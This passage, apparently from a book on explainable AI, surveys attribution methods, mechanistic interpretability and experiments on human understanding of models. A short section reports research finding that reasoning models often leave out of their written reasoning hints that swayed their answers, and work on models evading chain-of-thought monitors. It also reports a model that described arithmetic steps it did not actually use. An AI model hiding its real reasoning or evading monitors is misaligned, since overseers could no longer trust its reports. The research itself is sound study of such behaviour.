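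Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, as LIME's slope of 1 and SHAP's score of 0 were for the tiny network and the input 0.5. But users will be misled if they take both numbers to describe what would happen if the input were a little higher.

### What an attribution score cannot tell

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that people cannot, in general, use some scores to answer this question. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each input, it scores each input as if that input's function were the whole model.

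The tiny network, which computes |x|, illustrates the proof. Its average output is 1/2, and so is its output for the input 0.5. The same is true of the function 1 − |x| and of a function that always outputs 1/2, so all three get a SHAP score of 0 for that input. But raising the input slightly from 0.5 raises |x|, lowers 1 − |x| and leaves the constant function's output unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such examples always exist if the class of models is flexible enough. For any behaviour near an input and any score, some model has both, because the model can be changed far from the input until the average gives that score. If someone uses the score to decide whether the output would rise or fall, then in the worst case their success rates for rising and falling models add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

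A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks are that bad, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

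The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. Suppose that the output can change no faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would have a 92% chance of detecting this. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

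A later experiment also found that explanations are weakest at predicting the direction of an effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28 and showed no significant relation to their direction.

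A feature ranking that is faithful to one model may still not be what a regulator needs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers features that carry much the same information, such as an applicant's income and their ratio of debt to income. If a lender retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed, the two features may swap places in the ranking. If two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, a ranking without ties cannot be both faithful to each model and stable, because a stable ranking must be the same for both.

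Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of this and found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but it means reporting some features as tied. SHAP is not at fault when the ranking flips, since the models really do differ. But a lender that tells an applicant that income mattered most may be reporting a result that would change if the model were retrained.

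### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

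In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. On the minimalist standard, this omission matters because the hint made the difference to the answer.

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a model had to work through the steps in writing to succeed, it had much more trouble hiding what it was doing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about calculations the model can't do without it than about influences that can affect the answer without being written down. Newer models have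 since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

### What the radiologist can conclude

Suppose that an engineer now tests the radiologist's heatmap by randomising the network's weights. If the heatmap still highlights the bright area, it shows what stands out in the scan and should not be used to explain the grade. If the heatmap changes, the engineer can then replace the bright area with ordinary tissue from similar scans. If the grade stays the same, either the heatmap is wrong or another part of the scan was enough for that grade by itself. The engineer could tell which by replacing both parts.

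If the grade changes, the radiologist has good evidence that the heatmap's bright area mattered to this grade. The test doesn't show whether the network responded to dense tissue or to a flaw in the image, whether a similar area would matter in the next patient's scan, or whether the grade is correct. To learn what the network does with the bright area, the engineer has to find the units that respond to it and follow their effects through the later layers.

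## Explaining a network by what happens inside it

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find the parts of a trained network, work out what each part does, and show how the parts together produce the output. The engineer who traces what the network does with the radiologist's bright area does this on a small scale. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that people need such research to understand how a network works as a whole.

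### Why separate techniques may not add up

Kästner and Crook describe most explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match one to each audience and situation. They accept that this often works. But neither counterfactual explanations nor LIME lets anyone predict how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs, and they think collecting many such explanations would not change this.

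Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A heatmap that highlights the label shows that the label mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these units can explain the error and expect similar ones with other labels.

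Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, using several strategies that support each other. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler functions. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from these parts to see whether it behaves the same way. Chris Olah and colleagues used all three on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the units in its first five layers into families according to what each responded to, then traced the connections that led to units for curves. To check whether those units were instead recognising particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One member then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Although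 the circuit has about 50,000 weights, what it does can be described in a few sentences. It combines simple edge filters into lines, and lines into curves.

This example supports the strategies better than it supports the claim about whole systems, because knowing how InceptionV1 detects curves doesn't explain how it recognises a dog. But the CLIP case shows that a partial account can be enough to predict a failure.

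### From a part that matters to a mechanism

Erasmus and colleagues applied the new mechanist account from the philosophy of biology to a network's units and layers, so for them the full calculation is a mechanistic explanation. Interpretability researchers want explanations in terms of parts with recognisable roles, which single units often lack. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see both kinds of explanation as legitimate, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms and neither level is more real than the other. For example, the firing of a nerve cell is one step in a brain process and has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels.

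The harder problem is showing what a part of a network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that showing that the part matters is not enough. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed regions downstream. Similarly, when researchers switch off one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input.

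Hu and colleagues say that to establish a part's role, researchers should state what operation it performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not. Researchers then have to find out how the roles depend on each other.

### Whether networks contain explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

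- It is *model-level*: it concerns the network itself, and not the surrounding software that picks the next word or runs tools.
- It is *ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. Explaining a pen's fall by a push from the aether would fail this condition.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step. "Metals expand when heated" fails, but an account of atoms that vibrate more strongly and move apart passes.
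- It is *falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could refute.

The third condition excludes many explanations that Hempel would have accepted, since a general law can support a deduction without describing any steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that a network that handles new cases well already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the computations and representations it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation*, and the researcher's task is to recover it. An account is *explanatorily faithful* if it matches what the network computes at each layer as well as its final output. For the tiny network, the formula max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is explanatorily faithful because it matches both hidden units and the output. The formula √(x²) always gives the same output but is not explanatorily faithful, because the network never squares anything.

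Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for ur-explanations by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. In the original argument, the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true and things like electrons did not exist. Likewise, a network's success with new data would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to real structure in the world. They apply the same reasoning to a researcher's account of the network, which is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activity at each layer and the effects of interventions.

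The first step shows only that a successful network has picked up something real, which may not be what it was meant to detect. The network in the tank story succeeded by picking up the weather. The second step gives a good reason to trust an account that passes demanding tests, but not to think that no other account would pass them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

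People must also be able to understand what researchers recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism. They offer no argument for it, but say that the field could not succeed if networks relied heavily on concepts that no human could grasp. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect such concepts, since scientists who lack a concept for something unfamiliar usually invent one.

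### Virtues and compression

Two research teams studied the same small network and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, although both explanations seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite this case to show that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. They assemble a list of *explanatory virtues*, features that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The three they consider most important for choosing are simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that nobody had when forming the explanation) and being hard to vary. They define the last with a score:

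score(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term measures how well the explanation E predicts the data, and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. An explanation that researchers can patch after every failure without making it much more complex is not hard to vary.

They find that work on individual circuits is good for making testable causal claims but poor for unifying explanations, because researchers usually explain each task separately and have few general laws to appeal to.

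Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the idea of simplicity to propose more generally that a good explanation *compresses* what it explains. An equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions because the motion is regular. This would explain why the list of 11 million weights disappoints the radiologist, because the list is accurate but leaves nothing out. But compression isn't enough by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They therefore count only compressions that help people understand, so we can't judge an explanation by its length alone.

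How one measures description length also matters. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers have usually preferred autoencoders that use few features at a time, which favours longer lists of narrower features. But picking one feature from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, compared with about 20 for a list of a million. Replacing two features from the short list with one from the long list therefore barely shortens the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the total description length in this way avoids unwanted splitting of features.

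They also favour *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a guarantee of how well the network performs. Without an explanation, proving that the tiny network gives the right answer for every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 means running it 2,001 times. Someone who knows that one hidden unit is off on each side of zero needs to check only two cases. A good explanation shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much, so the method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

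### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in 2024, answers "36+59=". A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers process the information at each token. The neurons in those other layers often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement for these layers with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

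They then built a version of the replacement for this one sum. They added a correction wherever its results differed from the original model's, and fixed the attention layers' behaviour at what it had been in the original. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. They removed the features that contributed least and grouped similar ones by hand. To find out what each feature responded to, they plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

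The model adds 36 and 59 along several parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. A third path has intermediate precision. Together the paths yield 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model uses features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as a memorised addition table. It needs an intermediate step of this kind because a feature receives a weighted sum. If s(a, b) is what a feature receives for a + b, then

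s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 has two positive numbers on the left, so at least one number on the right must also be positive. This means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature computed directly from the two numbers being added can be active exactly when their sum is 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account in the original model by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 92 might have been expected because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Reversing the features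 for rough size suppressed the size estimate and left the last-digit path alone. These results meet much of Hu and colleagues' standard, because the account predicted what would stay the same as well as what would change.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had used the schoolbook method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, with no carried 1. The model's reply therefore explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but not why the model answered "95". The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

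Lindsey and colleagues also found that the "6 plus 9" feature is active outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal began, 1959, ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is unification on a small scale, since one feature explains behaviour in two very different tasks.

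### What the tracing left unexplained

The corrections that Ameisen and colleagues added affect later features, but the graph does not trace what caused them, so each one is a gap in the explanation. Across texts in general, the replacement's reconstruction error was 21.7%. Holding the attention layers fixed left another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For some tasks, that reason is what needs explaining. For example, when the model picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it had identified 1945 as correct.

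Nobody knows what share of the addition the three paths explain. The researchers chose not to measure whether the parts they highlighted were sufficient, because they had left out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that detect that the text is a maths problem. Not finding a carried 1 is therefore weaker evidence than the findings about the paths. Philosophers of biology would call this account a sketch of a mechanism, because several of its parts and connections have passed causal tests but gaps remain between the question and the answer.

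Addition was also an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could check every feature on every sum. Even so, they at first mislabelled some features when working from examples of text, describing a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether there is one correct description

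A larger autoencoder may split what a smaller one represents as a single feature, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which is right. Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for a feature that makes the model write "during". They tried twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no single feature was active for all of them.

Williams and colleagues reply that researchers should stop searching for the "One True Decomposition". Biologists do not ask whether an animal really consists of organs or of cells, and researchers can likewise choose the division that helps them predict or control a network. This is a good answer when the descriptions are compatible, but it doesn't help with the two contradictory mechanisms for one small network, because the network can implement at most one of them.

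Later evidence suggests looking for stability above the level of individual features and components. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained autoencoders learned different features that covered much the same region of the network's activity. They also cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. Researchers may therefore agree on how a network solves a problem before they agree on a list of its parts.

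### Whether the method can keep up

Nobody can inspect billions of weights one by one, but Kästner and Crook argue that researchers don't have to, because patterns recur within a network and findings about one network may transfer to others. The addition case gives their argument some support. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in a smaller model, and other researchers had already described similar parallel rules of thumb in language models. But even when the method worked, tracing one answer took a trained researcher an hour or two, not counting the follow-up experiments.

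Transfer would be much easier if there were general laws about which mechanisms networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher who only catalogues features to a biologist who names every beetle without studying how beetles evolved. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" and proposes that a mathematical theory of training could explain how and why mechanisms form.

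### Whether it answers the question

Describing a mechanism answers Zednik's how-question, which mainly engineers ask. A pupil who wants to learn addition would learn more from the schoolbook method, even though the model didn't use it. A loan applicant would learn little from a graph of features unless someone used it to work out which facts had led to the refusal.

Safety auditors often want to know whether a network contains anything dangerous. Finding a harmful mechanism can answer that question, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method would very likely miss important problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that, given their first condition, an explanation of one network may not explain what many AI systems do, because these systems call tools, run a model repeatedly or combine several models.

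## Testing whether a person understands

Suppose engineers trace what the network did with the bright area in the radiologist's scan and write a true account of it. The radiologist may read the account and still not understand why the scan got its grade. Testing whether she understands requires deciding what counts as understanding, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Grasping an explanation

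Erasmus and colleagues draw on three theories of understanding, which differ over what understanding requires besides having an explanation. For Henk de Regt, the explanation must come from a theory that is intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. De Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a sign of intelligibility is that people can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) follows this proposal closely. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating it in a sealed container raises the pressure, before working out by how much. Someone who understands the tiny network that computes |x| can see that −7 and 7 give the same output. By this standard, the radiologist should be able to say roughly how the grade would change if the bright area were fainter,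 without running the network.

Michael Strevens holds that understanding means grasping a *correct* explanation, and that grasping is a psychological state. If the heatmap highlights an area that did not affect the grade, it doesn't give the radiologist an understanding of the grade, however easily she follows it. Kareem Khalifa also requires a grasp of explanations, but describes grasping as a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge. On this view, she also needs good grounds for accepting the heatmap, such as knowing that it changed when engineers randomised the network's weights. A radiologist who happened to get a faithful heatmap and accepted it without question would not meet this requirement.

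The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, the computer scientist) thought that people can understand without an explanation. Páez reports one of his examples, the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who watches it turn may come to understand why a planet sometimes seems to move backwards, even if they can't put it into words. Scientists also gain causal knowledge by observing and manipulating things, and Lipton argued that much of this knowledge remains tacit. A radiologist who edited scans and watched the grades change might learn about the network in the same way. If Lipton is right, a test that requires people to state the network's rule will fail some who understand it.

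### Páez's proposal

Páez uses such cases to argue that researchers should aim at understanding instead of explanation. A subway map shows the wrong distances and puts the tunnels in the wrong places, but it has the right lines, stations and intersections, and the distortions make the subway easier to understand. A surrogate model can likewise make a neural network easier to understand if it meets three conditions. It must fit the network well enough, its users must know where it is inaccurate, and they must be able to follow it with the knowledge and time they have. The last condition matters because a physics student can expect to master the best explanations in physics one day, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a neural network won't become a computer scientist.

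The obvious objection is that a false account gives no understanding. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire, does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

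Newton's laws give almost exactly the right forces on a bridge, whereas the vandals had nothing to do with the fire. Páez's answer therefore works only for surrogates that are roughly right about the factors the model used.

Páez also argues that understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the model behind it. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Similarly, people who change a network's inputs and watch its outputs get only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". This seems to conflict with Páez's use of Lipton, for whom such tinkering is a source of understanding. The two views could be reconciled if tinkering teaches people about cases like those they have tried, and only unfamiliar cases can show whether they have learned more.

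### Four tests

These accounts suggest abilities that an examiner can test. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses two tests of a person's understanding of the model. In *forward simulation*, the person predicts the model's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they change the input so that the output changes. An examiner can also ask the person to spot the model's errors or to answer what-if questions about the target phenomenon. The table applies all four tests to the network that gives high risk scores to patients with many blood tests.

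| Test | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What score will a patient with 30 blood tests get? | a high one |
| Counterfactual simulation | What change to the record would lower the score? | fewer blood tests |
| Error detection | Whose score is probably too high? | a healthy person whose employer requires regular tests |
| What-if question about the disease | Would cancelling the tests make the patient less likely to have it? | no, because the tests don't cause the disease |

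Someone who knows the network but no medicine can pass the first two tests. The others require knowledge of patients and doctors.

Forward simulation comes closest to de Regt's criterion, but a person can also pass this test by doing the arithmetic on paper, which the criterion rules out. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people run simple models by hand and predict the effects of small changes to the input. People's answers were less accurate for models that needed more operations. To test for knowledge in Khalifa's sense, an examiner would also have to ask people how they know their answers are right.

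### Why feeling that one understands is not enough

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them. A review of clinical studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that 25 of 33 studies reported better understanding with explanations, but many relied on clinicians' own ratings. In one of the 33, clinicians' actual understanding often differed from what they thought they understood. Across explainable AI research as a whole, only about 0.7% of papers tested their explanations on people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

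Psychologists have long known that such ratings can mislead. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts work by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. People may mistake the pleasant ease of following a clear account for an ability to use what they have read. They can also underestimate how much they have learned. In a classroom study by Deslauriers and colleagues, students learned more from active exercises than from lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because the exercises took more effort.

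Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, recount that classroom study and compare how predictable an AI system feels with how well people can predict it. They asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a program that labels the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions but did not make it feel less predictable.

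People's feeling of understanding still helped to predict how many answers they got right, so it can be weak evidence about who understands a system better without being evidence that an explanation has helped. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and their trust. Those ratings don't show whether anyone became better at predicting the system.

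### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people's abilities instead of their feelings, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group had no help. The others all saw the same predictions, from a model that used either two or eight features and whose weights were either visible or hidden. Those shown the two-feature model's weights could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

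Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. The effect was large, about 0.9 standard deviations when converted from the published test statistic. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better to copy the model's price.

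The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it gave bathrooms so much weight. People who could see the weights made estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations on the same conversion. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. People who saw only a black box tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would adjust for the layout, so they expected a lower prediction. Having this lower figure in mind may have helped them estimate the price better, although they understood the model less well.

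A later experiment with 800 people supports the idea that distraction was the cause. People who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to the inflated price, this time by almost 0.4 standard deviations. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the difference for this apartment disappeared. The participants were laypeople and the models were weighted sums, so the numbers may not hold for doctors or neural networks. But the experiments show that a person can predict what a model will output and still miss its mistakes.

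### How accurate a heatmap has to be

People who use neural networks usually get a heatmap or a similar summary, which may be only partly faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by showing 200 people graphs of a fluctuating line and asking which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley, which was hard to distinguish from the random fluctuations around it. A heatmap marked the stretch, but in three of the four groups the researchers had shifted it partly to one side. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

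| Overlap of heatmap and true stretch | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap, in standard deviations | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 (inconclusive) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

A moderately inaccurate heatmap was therefore almost useless, and making it less accurate changed little. Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people, since many in that group stayed near 50%. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without one.

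With the perfect heatmap, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly. When Baer and colleagues asked them what pattern the AI used, 12 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. Lipton could say that the other 11 had tacit understanding. Strevens would have to ask whether they had grasped the correct explanation without being able to state it, or had learned a trick for reading heatmaps. An examiner could test this by asking them to redraw part of a graph so that the AI would change its answer.

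People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With the perfect heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least accurate heatmap, 37% still agreed, although as a group they did barely better than guessing.

How well people understand a model also depends on the form of the explanation and the reader's background. A rejected loan applicant might be told that an income of £40,000 would have led to approval, or that any income between £40,000 and £60,000 would have. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that explanations with such ranges significantly improved people's understanding of a model, whereas those with single values did not. However, the two forms did not differ significantly in how well people could imitate the AI afterwards. In an experiment with human resources managers, *Explained, yet misunderstood*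 (2025) found that showing which factors influenced a recommendation helped only those who knew a lot about AI. Detailed lists of the model's criteria lowered understanding regardless of how much the managers knew about AI.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many experiments test whether explanations help people make better decisions, not whether they help people predict what the model will do. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 such studies, all on classification tasks. People given an AI's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of this gain came from the predictions. People given both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the predictions alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly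 chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with only predictions about 52.5% of the time.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it did not differ significantly from zero. Feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and similar examples did not differ significantly in their effects.

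Some studies found clear benefits that the average does not show. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 laypeople classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results vary. It reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews but hardly helped them judge the sentiment of texts. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained little that people could not already see for themselves.

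Explanations can also make people follow an AI without making them better at judging it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones and did not improve average accuracy.

People may need feedback to tell the two apart. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. No study randomly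 assigned people to get feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Neither figure measures the effect of explanations themselves, because the comparison is with the better party working alone.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a different benefit of explanation, based on two experiments with experts who could delegate tasks to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

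### What the experiments and the theories measure

Decision accuracy is a poor measure of understanding. A person can make good decisions by copying an accurate model without understanding it, and even a perfect understanding of the model doesn't improve decisions on cases it already gets right. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's outputs, so the figure of 0.09 is weak evidence about whether explanations help people understand models.

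Forward simulation is a better test, but it tests whether a person understands the model. De Regt, Strevens and Khalifa developed their theories for scientists who want to understand phenomena such as the behaviour of gases. The two kinds of understanding differ in the case of the blood tests, but they coincided in Baer's experiment because the simulated AI was always right and used the same pattern that defined the classes.

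Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines*, propose tests made up of questions about the phenomenon itself. They treat understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, so the same questions can test a person or a machine. Some questions test knowledge of facts, others require an explanation, and the most demanding require the respondent to say what would happen if circumstances were different. To find out what deep patient could teach physicians about schizophrenia, researchers could question physicians in this way before and after they studied the model. The researchers would need questions whose answers somebody already knows, and these are scarce where a model's predictions go beyond current science.

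A high score is also ambiguous, especially if the machine's training text may have contained the answers. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* therefore requires a machine to use a theory's consequences in a new context. Alternatively, it counts a machine as having understood something if the machine can pass that understanding on to a human expert. But the expert's progress doesn't show where the understanding came from. People can learn about the planets from an orrery, which understands nothing, and an expert might likewise learn from a machine by studying how it behaves.

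## Using a prediction to understand the world

Physicians who want to learn about schizophrenia from the deep patient model need to know that what it has learned is true of patients. Sullivan argues that a shortage of evidence for this limits their understanding more than the model's opacity does. She calls this shortage *link uncertainty*: "a lack of scientific and empirical evidence" for the link between a model and its target phenomenon.

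Sullivan argues against a common view in the philosophy of science, that simple models give the most understanding because people can see how they work and what would happen if something changed. On that view, scientists who turn to large neural networks give up understanding to gain accuracy. Sullivan begins with a model that everyone can follow, and shows that it too explains nothing about real cities until someone collects evidence about them.

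### Schelling's model of segregation

Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many cities are racially segregated. In his model, two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races, and the empty squares stand for vacant houses. Everyone wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own race, and any coin below that threshold moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no coin has to move.

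A coin with eight neighbours stays if three of them are of its own kind (37.5%) and moves if only two are (25%). This preference is mild, since people who have it will accept being outnumbered. No coin has to move even if the two kinds are perfectly mixed, alternating like the colours of a chessboard. But in a random mixture of equal numbers, about one in seven coins with eight neighbours has at most two of its own kind among them. When such a coin moves away, any neighbours of its own kind lose one of their few similar neighbours and may have to move too, and the board ends up segregated.

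Schelling asked whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He answered with a model that gives a *how-possibly explanation*, an account of how something could come about. Explaining how segregation does come about in a real city requires a *how-actually explanation*. For that, researchers also need evidence that the city's residents have such preferences and that these preferences affect where they move.

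Nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model. Tests by W. A. V. Clark in the early 1990s provided limited evidence. Sullivan points out that if research had instead traced all segregation to institutional racism or racial prejudice, the model would not explain any real city. The coins would still move the same way, and people would understand the model just as well.

The link does not require the model to resemble a city. On the board, moving costs nothing and no landlord turns anyone away. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model represents something if people can translate facts about the model into true claims about that thing. For example, the fact that segregation is inevitable on Schelling's board translates into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences of this kind is susceptible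 to segregation. Similarly, someone who knows how to convert a colour negative of a portrait can draw the same conclusions about the face from it as from the ordinary print. Sullivan concludes that we can learn about a disease from a neural network whose calculations look nothing like the disease, provided that someone can make the translation.

### How much can stay hidden

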